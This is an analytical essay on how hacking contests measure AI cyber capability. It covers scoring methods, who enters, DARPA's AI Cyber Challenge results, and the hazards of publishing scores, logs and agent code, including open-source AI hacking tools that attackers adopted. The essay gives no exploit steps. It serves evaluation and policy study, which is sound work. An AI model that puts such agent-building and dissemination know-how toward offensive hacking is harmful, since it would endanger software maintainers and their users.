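Some organisers prefer to change the scoring method instead of correcting the scores. In June 2026, the security firm OtterSec ran a problem based on a first-person shooter. Teams worked out how the game's software and network messages functioned, then built cheats and bots to win matches against each other. The problem had no flag that every team could reach, so teams could always improve.

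In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) uses this problem to argue for relative scoring. A Jeopardy problem is either solved or not, and once AI solves nearly all of them, the remaining differences come from luck or from spending more on tokens. OtterSec is putting $100,000 towards contests that try alternatives. Debono wants to leave enough choices in the game that a person can still find an advantage that other teams and their models miss, without banning AI.

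Existing formats score teams relative to each other, but Debono finds faults in them. Attack-defence contests need a handful of people per team, and preparation or tricks with the rules can matter more than finding flaws. In "king of the hill" contests, organisers run each team's program repeatedly and award points every round. A team that develops a better program slowly may never catch up with one that started early. Debono suggests counting only a team's best rounds, or making later rounds worth more. It is also unclear how to turn categories such as cryptography into games like the shooter.

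Relative scoring could keep a contest interesting, which is what Debono wants from it. But it doesn't provide a fixed scale for tracking AI from year to year. In the usual model for games, the chance that team $i$ beats team $j$ depends on the difference between their abilities:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_i-a_j)}}$$

If every team's ability rises by the same amount, each team wins and loses as often as before, so the scoreboard looks the same after a year of rapid progress as after a year of none. Chess ratings have a similar limitation because they reflect results against other rated players.

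Organisers could provide a scale by keeping last year's winning bot in the game. If a new bot beat it in 90% of matches, a third bot that beat the new one equally often would extend the scale upwards. Unlike a list of problems, the scale would have no maximum. But the game would have to stay the same, and teams could then study the old bot and exploit its weaknesses. A bot that beats last year's winner this way may still lose to bots that the old winner beat.

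### Fixed benchmarks and saturation

A static benchmark avoids most of this work. If two models attempt the same problems with the same budget and scaffold, nobody needs to estimate how the difficulty changed. Contamination can still favour the newer model.

The larger difficulty is that good models solve nearly all the problems. Of Cybench's 40 problems, one model might solve 38 and another 39. In the logistic model, that extra solve raises the odds of success from 19 to 39. The second model might be considerably better, or it might have been lucky once. Testers could repeat the attempts to reduce the effect of luck, but the result would still depend on one or two unusually hard problems.

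A harder test may not help for long. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's newest models beat AISI's Zero Energy range the first time it was used on them. Their results distinguished them from the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but success rates won't distinguish the next model from GPT-6.2 Astra if both succeed every time. AISI could still compare how long the models take and how much they cost, much as picoCTF now ranks its top 50 by speed.

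Organisers can, at least in principle, keep making new contest problems harder without limit, but they need a way to link each new set to the last. Exam boards do this by reusing a few secret questions from earlier papers. A public contest would struggle to do the same because its problems don't stay secret. The reference agent is a more practical link because organisers can keep it private. They could also run it on a fixed benchmark that it hasn't saturated. If its benchmark score stays the same while its contest score falls, the contest has probably become harder. If both scores fall, organisers should first check whether the agent still works properly.

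## Who enters, who stays away and what they report

A reference agent can show whether a contest has become harder, but not whether the best AI agents entered it. Entry is voluntary, so the results depend on who thinks a contest is worth entering. Much of what the public hears about the results comes from entrants with something to sell.

### Recruiting for AI vs. Humans

Petrov and Volkov published a record of how they recruited AI teams for their first contest.

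| Group | Invited | Accepted | Came unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups selling AI hacking tools | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading AI companies | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Only two of the 14 invitations succeeded, while four teams came without one. CAI, the best agent in the contest, was among those four. The AI company that accepted was apparently Anthropic, since its team, listed as FCT, came 30th, the same place as Claude. (The paper names only two of the three individuals' teams, so the third may have dropped out.)

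The organisers had expected startups to want the publicity of beating a large share of the human teams, but most of the nine startups didn't reply. Petrov and Volkov suggest that these startups sell to particular customers and don't need to prove themselves in public, or that they have other credentials, such as a high rank in a bug bounty programme, where companies pay outsiders to report flaws.

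That is partly a guess, because few startups answered. It is plausible for a startup with a good bounty record, since flaws found in real products should impress a buyer more than solved puzzles. But there are at least two other explanations. A startup that advertises an expert hacking agent could be badly embarrassed if it finished behind students, though this explanation is a little weaker because teams could play under an obscure name, as Anthropic seems to have done. The prize was also small. If Alias Robotics had won the entire $7,500, it would have earned $15 for each of the 500 hours it had spent developing CAI. Organisers could test these two explanations by offering some startups a larger prize and promising others anonymity.

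Absences affect the best score and the average differently. For example, if ten agents would solve 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the problems, their average score would be 55%. If the three weakest stay away, the best score is still 100% but the average rises to 70%. If the three strongest stay away, the best score falls to 70% and the average to 40%.

The best score in an open contest is therefore a lower bound on what AI can do, whether or not weak agents enter. The average is much less useful. In AI vs. Humans, the seven agents solved 87% of the problems on average, but that is weak evidence about AI hacking agents in general, especially as two of the seven were Palisade's own.

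The lower bound may also be well below the best agent's ability. Palisade knew of 18 possible outside entrants, 14 it had invited and four that came uninvited, and at most six took part. If those six had been chosen at random, there would have been a one-in-three chance that they included the strongest of the 18. The real chance could be higher or lower, because developers of strong agents have more to show off but probably also have better-paid work available.

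### Advertising a good rank

In February 2026 an AI team finished 20th of 362 in BearcatCTF, solving 40 of 44 problems. Its developers announced a top 6% finish (claw-stack, *24 Hours, 40 Challenges*). The contest was student-run and had problems for all skill levels, according to CTFtime (2026). The rank is accurate, but it doesn't show how many other contests the team had entered or whether the developers would have announced 200th place.

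An agent with a one in ten chance of finishing in the top 10% of any given contest has a 52% chance ($1-0.9^7$) of doing so at least once in seven contests, and an 88% chance in 20. There are hundreds of contests a year, so the owner of a mediocre agent can keep entering it until it gets a result worth advertising. The owner can also report the agent's best rank during a contest, as Alias Robotics did when it averaged CAI's best ranks instead of its final ones.

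Sellers sometimes publish bad results. Anthropic reported that Claude had solved nothing in two expert contests in 2025. The following year, however, accounts of its entries in the collegiate defence contests came from other people.

One remedy for selective reporting would be for entrants to register in advance, as drug companies do with clinical trials. They would state which contests they planned to enter, and with which model, scaffold and budget. The organisers would then publish every registered agent's final result, including withdrawals, so readers could see how many attempts it took to get a good rank. Organisers already post final scoreboards, but the team names often don't show which entrants are AI.

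Registration would not bring in the agents that stay away, and it might deter a few more, because a bad result would certainly become public. Developers could also practise privately on last year's problems and register only if they did well. A complete list would still make registered entrants' results much easier to interpret.

### Prizes from $7,500 to $29.5 million

The prize pool for AI vs. Humans was $7,500, and Neurogrid offered $50,000 in credits. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered far more, with prizes totaling $29.5 million (DARPA, 2024). The seven finalists each received $2 million in semifinal prizes. Averaged over all 42 entrants, that is about $333,000 each, enough to pay for serious engineering.

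The money attracted strong teams. The finalists included Theori, a company with eight wins in the DEF CON finals, and Shellphish, a group of more than 30 academic hackers (DARPA, 2025). The winner, Team Atlanta, combined people from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities.

### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

In the 2025 final, the teams' autonomous systems spent about 143 hours finding and repairing flaws in open-source programs written in C and Java. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, explains that the systems had no internet access apart from approved models and whatever they needed to build their software.

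The fullest analysis comes from Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*. (This is a different Zhang from the one who led *Cybench*.) The authors include members of three finalist teams, among them the winner, and people from the company that ran the contest. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand so that models couldn't know them from training. Systems could earn points in four ways:

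- An input that proved a flaw by making the program crash or misbehave earned one to two points.
- A patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working earned three to six.
- A correct judgement on whether a warning from another security tool was real earned half a point to one point.
- A report linking the findings on a single flaw could add up to seven points, or cost up to seven if a link was wrong.

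Most scores fell with time, so a last-minute patch was worth half as much as an immediate one. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. If a share $r$ of a team's submissions on a project was correct, the published examples fit a loss of $(1-r)^4$ of its points on that project. The loss was almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50% and 13% at 40%.

Together the competing systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Their final scores varied greatly, largely because systems broke down.

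| Team | Score | Prize in the final | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $4 million | Failed on one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $3 million | Stopped gaining ground partway through |
| Theori | 210.7 | $1.5 million | Stopped gaining ground; lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | none | Lost 13.5 points for inaccuracy |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | none | Wrong budget settings, among other faults |
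| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | none | A submission bug cost it most of its patch points |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | none | The main scheduler ran out of memory |

Trail of Bits and Theori probably stalled for the same reason. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which could crash a system that managed its disks badly. Without its accuracy penalty, Theori would have come second and won $1.5 million more.

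To find out how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried standard methods on them in a laboratory. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, and Claude Code, given proof of each flaw, correctly patched 33. They conclude that a system which applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Lacrosse's 9.6 points are therefore very weak evidence of how well its AI could find flaws. The researchers recommend that organisers of future contests enter their own baseline systems for comparison. These systems could also serve as reference agents.

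### What $152 paid for

DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task. The ACTION AI Institute, whose research contributed to Shellphish's system, describes this as the cost of finding and patching a flaw. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any single success, whether a proof, a patch, a judgement or a linked report.

The teams spent $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per success, that total implies about 2,400 successes, so the count probably includes many repeats. Lacrosse's broken system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Dividing the total by the 43 flaws patched gives about $8,300 per flaw. The $152 figure is far too low, but $8,300 is too high for a single system because seven teams were often working on the same flaws.

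The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues count 25. Woeste, writing in *Hack to the Future* for the organisation that coordinated the reports to software developers, says engineers reproduced 27. Not all of them mattered. The Apache POI project, for example, warns users to expect errors of any type when its software processes documents, so it doesn't treat an ordinary error as a security flaw.

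### The systems after the contest

Finalists had to publish their systems as open-source software. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) write that most of the published systems are still largely unusable by anyone else, because they depend on the contest's cloud infrastructure, which no longer exists. They offer their own program, OSS-CRS, for running such systems elsewhere. With it, Team Atlanta has found 25 flaws in 16 projects, according to Woeste. Fuzzing Brain's system has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and developers have patched 36 of those flaws.

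DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw, according to the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive. Theori now sells its system under the name Xint, while Trail of Bits has kept its own free. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt these systems. Theori had signed fewer than five, and some others thought their human security staff were enough.

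### Whether the prize measured a skill or created it

A contest meant to measure hacking skill can also increase it, so a government that tracked AI skill this way would partly be measuring the effect of its own spending. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, told Georgia Tech that the team had started out as "AI skeptics" and that the contest changed their minds. Teams found more than twice as large a share of the planted flaws in the final as in the semifinal, after the finalists had received $14 million and a year to improve their systems.

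Some of the improvement would have happened without the contest, because the models were getting better. Claude Code, a general-purpose product, could patch about half of the flaws. In November 2026 OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that the company's automated system had found 948 flaws in Linux and generated patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The contest probably made the skill develop sooner and spread more widely, but there is no comparable group of teams without prizes to measure the effect against.

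A small contest creates less skill because it mostly tests agents that people have already built. AI vs. Humans did prompt one entrant to spend 17 hours on an agent, but that is far less than two years of work by teams of engineers. A larger prize is more likely to attract the strongest developers, but it also adds more to the skill that the contest is meant to measure.

Prizes also influence which skills people develop. DARPA's finalists had generous credits for commercial models, so they had little reason to work on open ones, and only one team used a model it had fine-tuned. The results therefore show little about what an attacker could do with an open model.

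DARPA tried to favour defence by making a patch worth three times as much as a proof that a flaw existed. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw before it could earn points for fixing it. The organisers dropped that rule for the final because it disadvantaged systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them. But a system usually has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and attackers need that skill too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could adapt the systems to generate attacks. The contest didn't reward everything an attacker needs to do, because a proof only had to cause a crash, which is usually some way from a working attack. OpenAI's system covers the whole sequence of finding, exploiting and patching flaws.

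Evidence also suggests that AI is worse at patching flaws than at finding them. Zhang and colleagues had experts examine Claude Code's patches that had passed every automatic test, and 38% were wrong. The two most accurate of the top three teams still got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password tested two newer models on six difficult flaws and found few complete repairs. They conclude that AI patching needs skilled engineers to oversee it. Rewarding defence reduces the problem, but if AI finds flaws faster than it can fix them properly, a prize for doing both may still help attackers first.

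### Spending on tokens

Players also complain that spending more on AI now wins contests. Debono argues that a Jeopardy scoreboard increasingly measures each team's token budget. *The CTF scene is dead* calls open contests "pay-to-win" because a team that can run more agents for longer solves the problems sooner.

This is a serious problem for a student who wants to compete on skill, but it matters less for tracking dangerous capabilities, because attackers can spend money too.

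HalCTF, a contest held at DEF CON in August 2026, tried to limit the advantage of spending more. Entrants submitted autonomous agents, which all had to use the same central model service, according to AI Village's *HalCTF*. The news site Forkast described this as a way to remove the advantage of a bigger hardware budget. A shared service evens out spending only if it also limits how much each team can use. Sharing a service also means the contest compares scaffolds, the software built around the model, so it wouldn't show what someone with a better model or more money could achieve.

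### Players and problem-writers who leave

*The CTF scene is dead* describes strong teams that have stopped playing or now play with far fewer people. It also says PlaidCTF is no longer running. This is a particular loss for tracking AI because PlaidCTF was one of the two contests in which Claude solved nothing in 2025.

The people who write the problems have even more reason to stop. Most are volunteers who want others to enjoy their work and learn from it. Debono describes spending months on an original problem that a model released the day before the contest solved at the first attempt. Cheating also adds to the organisers' work. *We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams* reports that BYUCTF's organisers had to delay the final scoreboard for days while they dealt with disqualifications.

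Other players are much happier. *CTFs and AI*, by an organiser of the French contest Ph0wn, summarises responses to the contest's feedback form. About 30% of respondents just wanted to win, with or without AI, another 30% mainly wanted to learn, and 20% liked the new way of solving problems. Only about 10% said AI ruined their fun. Fewer than 30% had a paid AI account, which suggests that most weren't paying for an advantage, though the organiser thought nearly every team at the more competitive Insomni'hack had one. The unhappiest people seemed to be the problem-writers. People who had already given up on contests wouldn't have filled in the form, so the results may make players look more content than they are.

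Large contests still attract many people. Kearns and colleagues count 4,338 middle and high school students alone at picoCTF in 2026. Players' votes gave one March 2026 event, apparently DiceCTF's qualifying round, a weight of 93 out of 100 on CTFtime. One voter gave it full marks but complained that the last cryptography problems were "basically pay to win".

OtterSec's $100,000 fund is meant to keep hacking contests going by paying for new formats, such as ones with relative scoring. The company says its team wouldn't exist without these contests, so it has a business interest in their survival. But it has become more selective about sponsoring Jeopardy contests and urges other companies to do the same. If they do, organisers may lose funding for the format that is easiest to compare with benchmarks.

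A contest can become a worse measure of AI even if it keeps running. When strong human teams leave, an unchanged agent will rise in the rankings. If experienced problem writers leave, the problems may get worse, and one DiceCTF voter already thought that some had been rushed or written by AI. Debono's sample $5,000 budget for a 500-team contest allots $4,000 to prizes, $1,000 to computers and nothing to the writers. A government that wanted to rely on contests would probably have to start paying the writers.

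### Benchmarks that companies run themselves

With a static benchmark, an AI company can test its own model, choose the budget and decide whether to publish the score. A high hacking score may attract security customers, while a low one makes it easier to justify a release. A company that wants a low score doesn't have to falsify anything, because it can stop looking for better scaffolds once the result is reassuring.

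Contest organisers score the entries themselves, which gives companies less freedom in how they report results. But a company can skip a contest it expects to do badly in, and outsiders can't repeat the contest later under the same conditions. Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on any released model, as Project Zero did when it tripled the top score on one of Meta's tests. Neither a contest nor a rerun can check an unreleased model unless the company gives someone else access to it.

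## Information hazards of publishing results

Outsiders can check a competition result only if someone publishes the methods behind it, but those details may also help an attacker. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information can be specific, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea. News that a new kind of bomb works may encourage another country to build one, even without a blueprint.

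Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which can arise from information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search many possible methods for a good one, and publicity about a promising method shortens the search. Organisers therefore can't justify publishing something just by saying it was already on the internet. Clumsy secrecy can also backfire, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

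Bostrom doesn't estimate how common or serious the harms from published information are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness. For contests, how the harms and benefits compare depends on who learns from each thing that organisers and entrants publish, and how much of it those people could already have found elsewhere.

### Scores and problems

Scoreboards are usually published while the contest is still running, so officials, the public and attackers all learn roughly how good the agents are. By 2026 few attackers can have needed a contest to learn that AI can hack, since AI companies and government institutes announce stronger results themselves. A score is more useful to an attacker if the model is named. A ranking of open models by hacking skill would show a criminal which one to download, although the criminal could also find out with little effort by trying several.

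A live scoreboard shows each result to every team at once, so organisers who might want to withhold an alarming result have to arrange to do so before the contest starts.

The problems are mostly harmless because the flaws exist only in software written for the contest, though the techniques for attacking it may work elsewhere. AgentCTF, the 2026 contest for AI agents, carried slightly more risk because its tasks came from publicly disclosed flaws in real software, and some users may not have installed the fixes.

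The systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found real flaws as well as the planted ones. Publishing the real flaws immediately would have helped attackers. Instead, as Woeste explains, the security firm Ada Logics reproduced them and privately reported the confirmed ones to the software's developers. Some developers had fixed theirs before the report arrived, probably because the competing teams had given them the test programs that exposed the flaws.

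### Write-ups and logs

A write-up teaches a technique step by step. Students can learn from it, but so can attackers and models trained on it. A solution to a rare kind of problem may teach them more than another solution to a common kind, which adds little to the thousands already online. Players from a semi-retired top team told Include Security that problems about breaking symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message, were still harder for AI than other problems because fewer write-ups exist. If they are right, write-ups on neglected topics help students the most but also improve models the most.

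An agent's logs record what it tried, including what failed. After Neurogrid, 0ca published the model's reasoning for most of the problems that BoxPwnr solved, with replays and reports that link to the relevant steps. Readers can check how much a person helped, and other developers can learn where the models got stuck.

Logs of successful attacks can also serve as training data, as they did in the CTF-Dojo project. Someone could train an open model on such logs and then use it without safeguards. The logs from BoxPwnr's 30 or so problems would help little with this, but a contest that published the logs of a hundred teams might help a lot.

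### The code of winning agents

Agent code is the easiest contest output to misuse because people can run it without understanding it. After BSidesSF 2026, the winning team put its agent online with instructions for using it in other contests. According to Veria Labs' *CTF Agent*, the team built it in a weekend. The company sells large enterprises AI agents that find and exploit flaws, so the free release also advertises its products.

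The release probably added little to what attackers could do. At the same contest, Include Security's player ran Claude Code on a $100-a-month plan with a one-line prompt and occasional steering, which was enough to solve almost every problem. Veria Labs' agent was mainly faster and more convenient. A good programmer could apparently build something similar in a few days, but a novice couldn't, so the main concern is the convenience it offers novices.

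Attackers adopt published hacking tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* reports, based on Amazon's findings, that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* identifies CyberStrikeAI, an open-source AI hacking tool, on a server from the campaign. Its developer works in China and, according to a researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026), has some ties to the Chinese government. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes apparent attackers discussing another open-source tool, Hexstrike AI, on dark-web forums, which looks like an example of an attention hazard.

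Neither tool was a contest entry, and it isn't clear how much the attackers depended on them. The FortiGate attacker also used several commercial AI services, and the techniques were well known. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used the model DeepSeek in a general-purpose agent framework and did the successful break-ins partly by hand. Keeping contest agents secret would not have stopped that attacker.

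The AI Cyber Challenge released far more than an ordinary contest does. DARPA confirms that all seven finalists' systems are available as open source. The contest's official *Open Source Archive* also offers the problems, the infrastructure and the scoring program. *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), from the runner-up, Trail of Bits, announces a version of its system that runs on a typical laptop and fits an individual project's AI budget. This version could help both volunteers who maintain small programs and anyone who wants to attack those programs.

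Defenders have made some use of the systems. Besides the flaws that Team Atlanta and Fuzzing Brain have found since the contest, 42-b3yond-6ug has found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 previously unknown ones in other programs, according to Woeste. There is no matching count for attackers, who wouldn't report what they found, so these figures can't show whether the release helped defenders more than attackers.

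*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader case for giving defenders such agents. Tailored attacks used to take scarce expert labour, so attackers saved them for valuable targets. An agent that can try thousands of targets needs only a small success rate to be profitable. Zhuo and colleagues don't think that filtering training data or adding guardrails to models will hold such attackers back.

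Their argument supports giving hacking agents to defenders, but not necessarily to everyone. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. But much of the world's software depends on volunteers, and a list of approved defenders would leave most of them out.

### Reporting tiers in biology

Biology evaluators are more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies, sets out three levels of disclosure for tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. The table summarises the Forum's *Issue Brief*.

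| Tier | Who may see the information | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, models tested, main findings, limitations, harmless example tasks |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, chosen researchers and other AI developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, enhancements to the model |
| 3 | Those who need it to protect the model or the public | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private datasets |

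Enhancements to the model include scaffolding and fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. The Forum would therefore keep the design of a biology agent within trusted networks, while Veria Labs and the AI Cyber Challenge finalists posted their own agent designs for anyone to download.

Many of the experts whom the Forum consulted wanted the details of enhancements to be public, but too few for the Forum to put them in the first tier. The Forum suggests that public reports could still give the number of hours spent on improving a model, or general principles such as the use of tools. Under that rule, Petrov and Volkov could still have reported how long teams spent on their agents, but the teams could not have published their code.

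The companies in the Forum have a commercial reason to keep their methods private, and secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a company has tested its model half-heartedly. The Forum partly addresses this by noting that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous skill, in part so that outsiders can review the claim.

If a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the details private. This can give away the result, because readers can guess why a company that normally publishes full reports has published a short one.

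### What a reader needs to judge a result

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological skills, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's performance, how the model did, what it was compared with, and how the developer interpreted the result. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The score covers only the reporting, so a candid account of a bad test can score well. McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity.

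Eight of the 28 criteria don't apply to a hacking contest. Six concern human or AI graders, which a contest doesn't need because a program checks the flags, and two concern tests with no human comparison. A scoreboard published with the problems would meet roughly four of the remaining 20: the number of problems, the scoring method, an example problem and the agent's result. It would partly meet one more by giving the human teams' scores.

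The scoreboard would leave out the exact version of the model, the safeguards in force, the elicitation methods and any measure of uncertainty. It also wouldn't include criteria, set in advance, for which scores count as evidence that a dangerous skill is present or absent. Logs like those of 0ca provide some of this missing information, since they record which models the agent used and how it worked.

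So a reader who wants to judge a score needs some of the details that the Forum reserves for trusted networks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report but give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would confirm in the report that it had received them. They also show how to redact an example. They conceal the pathogen in an invented biology question and cut over a thousand words of laboratory procedure from the sample answer. The reader still learns the task's form and that it is about as hard as the average question in the test.

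The study of the AI Cyber Challenge by Zhang and colleagues shows how much more outsiders can learn from a fuller release. They used the code of all seven systems and the contest's database, and at least two security experts reviewed each system. This let them trace several low scores to crashes and wrong settings. But they often couldn't tell whether a system had missed a flaw because of limited ability or an engineering fault, because the logs didn't record enough. Organisers who want others to be able to analyse their results need to plan the logging before the contest.

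The organisers held that database, which is a further argument for openness. When a company tests its own model, a government sees what the company chooses to report. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its own diesel vehicles, as a warning. Contest records give officials some evidence outside AI developers' control, at least for the models that teams enter.

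### Biology and other risky skills

Cybersecurity suits open contests partly because organisers can invent a target that exists nowhere else. An agent that breaks into an imaginary company's website demonstrates a real skill without harming anyone. Biology is harder to test this way, because a good answer about a real pathogen might contain usable instructions for making it, and a question about an imaginary pathogen wouldn't test much knowledge of real biology.

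Developers can also patch software, often within days. There is no equally quick way to protect people from a new disease, since even a fast vaccine takes months. The difference is smaller in practice because organisations don't always fix their software. The AI-assisted attacks that Britain's cyber agency observed in late 2026 exploited old weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix.

Scoring also differs, since a program can check a flag instantly, while judging a laboratory procedure takes an expert or an experiment.

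Biology testers therefore use proxies, which are safer tasks that draw on similar skills. One of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples is a test of troubleshooting in virology experiments, which stands in for specialist laboratory advice and doesn't specifically include pathogens that people have used as weapons. A proxy like this reduces the hazard, but a good score on it is weaker evidence of real danger.

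Public contests that directly test AI on dangerous skills outside cybersecurity seem to be rare. The closest well-known example in biology is CASP, a contest begun in 1994 in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins before the answers are public. The problems are new, and a computer can compare each prediction with the measured shape. But the skill is mainly useful in ordinary biology and medicine, so a high score shows little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

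Defensive contests can also be open, even without automatic scoring. In August 2026, SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) announced the results of a contest for agents that respond to computer break-ins. Ninety working incident responders ran 1,775 tests on 123 entries, about 14 for each, and attacked the entries' safeguards. All five winning scaffolds are open source. Intruders might study them to learn how to avoid detection, but the code is probably more useful to defenders. Human judging on this scale would be hard to repeat, since few organisers could recruit 90 specialists every year.

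### Withholding, delay and private briefings

With a static benchmark, testers can publish a score and withhold the problems. A contest normally can't do this because every team sees the problems, but Berkeley RDI kept half of the tasks at AgentCTF hidden. Readers then have to trust the organisers that the hidden tasks are fair and work properly. Publishing one or two representative examples would help.

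Delayed write-ups are already customary on Hack The Box's practice site. In *Writeup for maschine Traceback*, d3vided asked for help opening a locked solution. Other users replied that the company discourages public write-ups of problems still in use, and that authors lock theirs with a code taken from the problem, so only someone who has already broken into the machine can read the solution. This protection depends on authors following the custom.

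Delaying publication is most useful when the danger fades faster than the educational value. A write-up of a software flaw is of little use to attackers once users have installed the fix, but it can still teach students. As better tools appear, an agent's code loses its value to attackers and defenders at about the same rate, so a delay mostly holds back both. A dangerous biological procedure may stay dangerous for decades. The Forum's suggestion to release information after, say, 12 months applies to weaknesses in models, which developers can fix.

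A fixed delay for every write-up also avoids drawing attention to particular ones. If organisers held back only the worrying solutions, attackers would know which problems to study.

Sealed logs would work better than delayed write-ups for checking AI entries. Organisers could require full logs from every AI team, publish which model each team used, its budget and how much human help it had, and let a university or government institute read the rest. Nobody could then collect the logs to train a model, but the institute could still investigate a suspicious result. The rules would also have to stop teams from posting their own logs, which might put off entrants such as 0ca who like to share their work, and companies that enter for the publicity.

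Private briefings suit findings that organisers can't safely explain in public, such as an unpatched flaw in real software or a reliable way around a model's safeguards. They add little when the finding is an ordinary contest score, which is already public.

Whether to publish an agent's code should depend on how far the agent is ahead of public tools. Withholding the BSidesSF winner's code would have protected very little, because anyone with an ordinary subscription could have solved almost all the same problems. If an agent in an expert contest solved problems that no public tool could, releasing its code would give many people an ability that few had before. The organisers could then ask the winners to let software developers and security teams use the agent for a few months before publishing the code.
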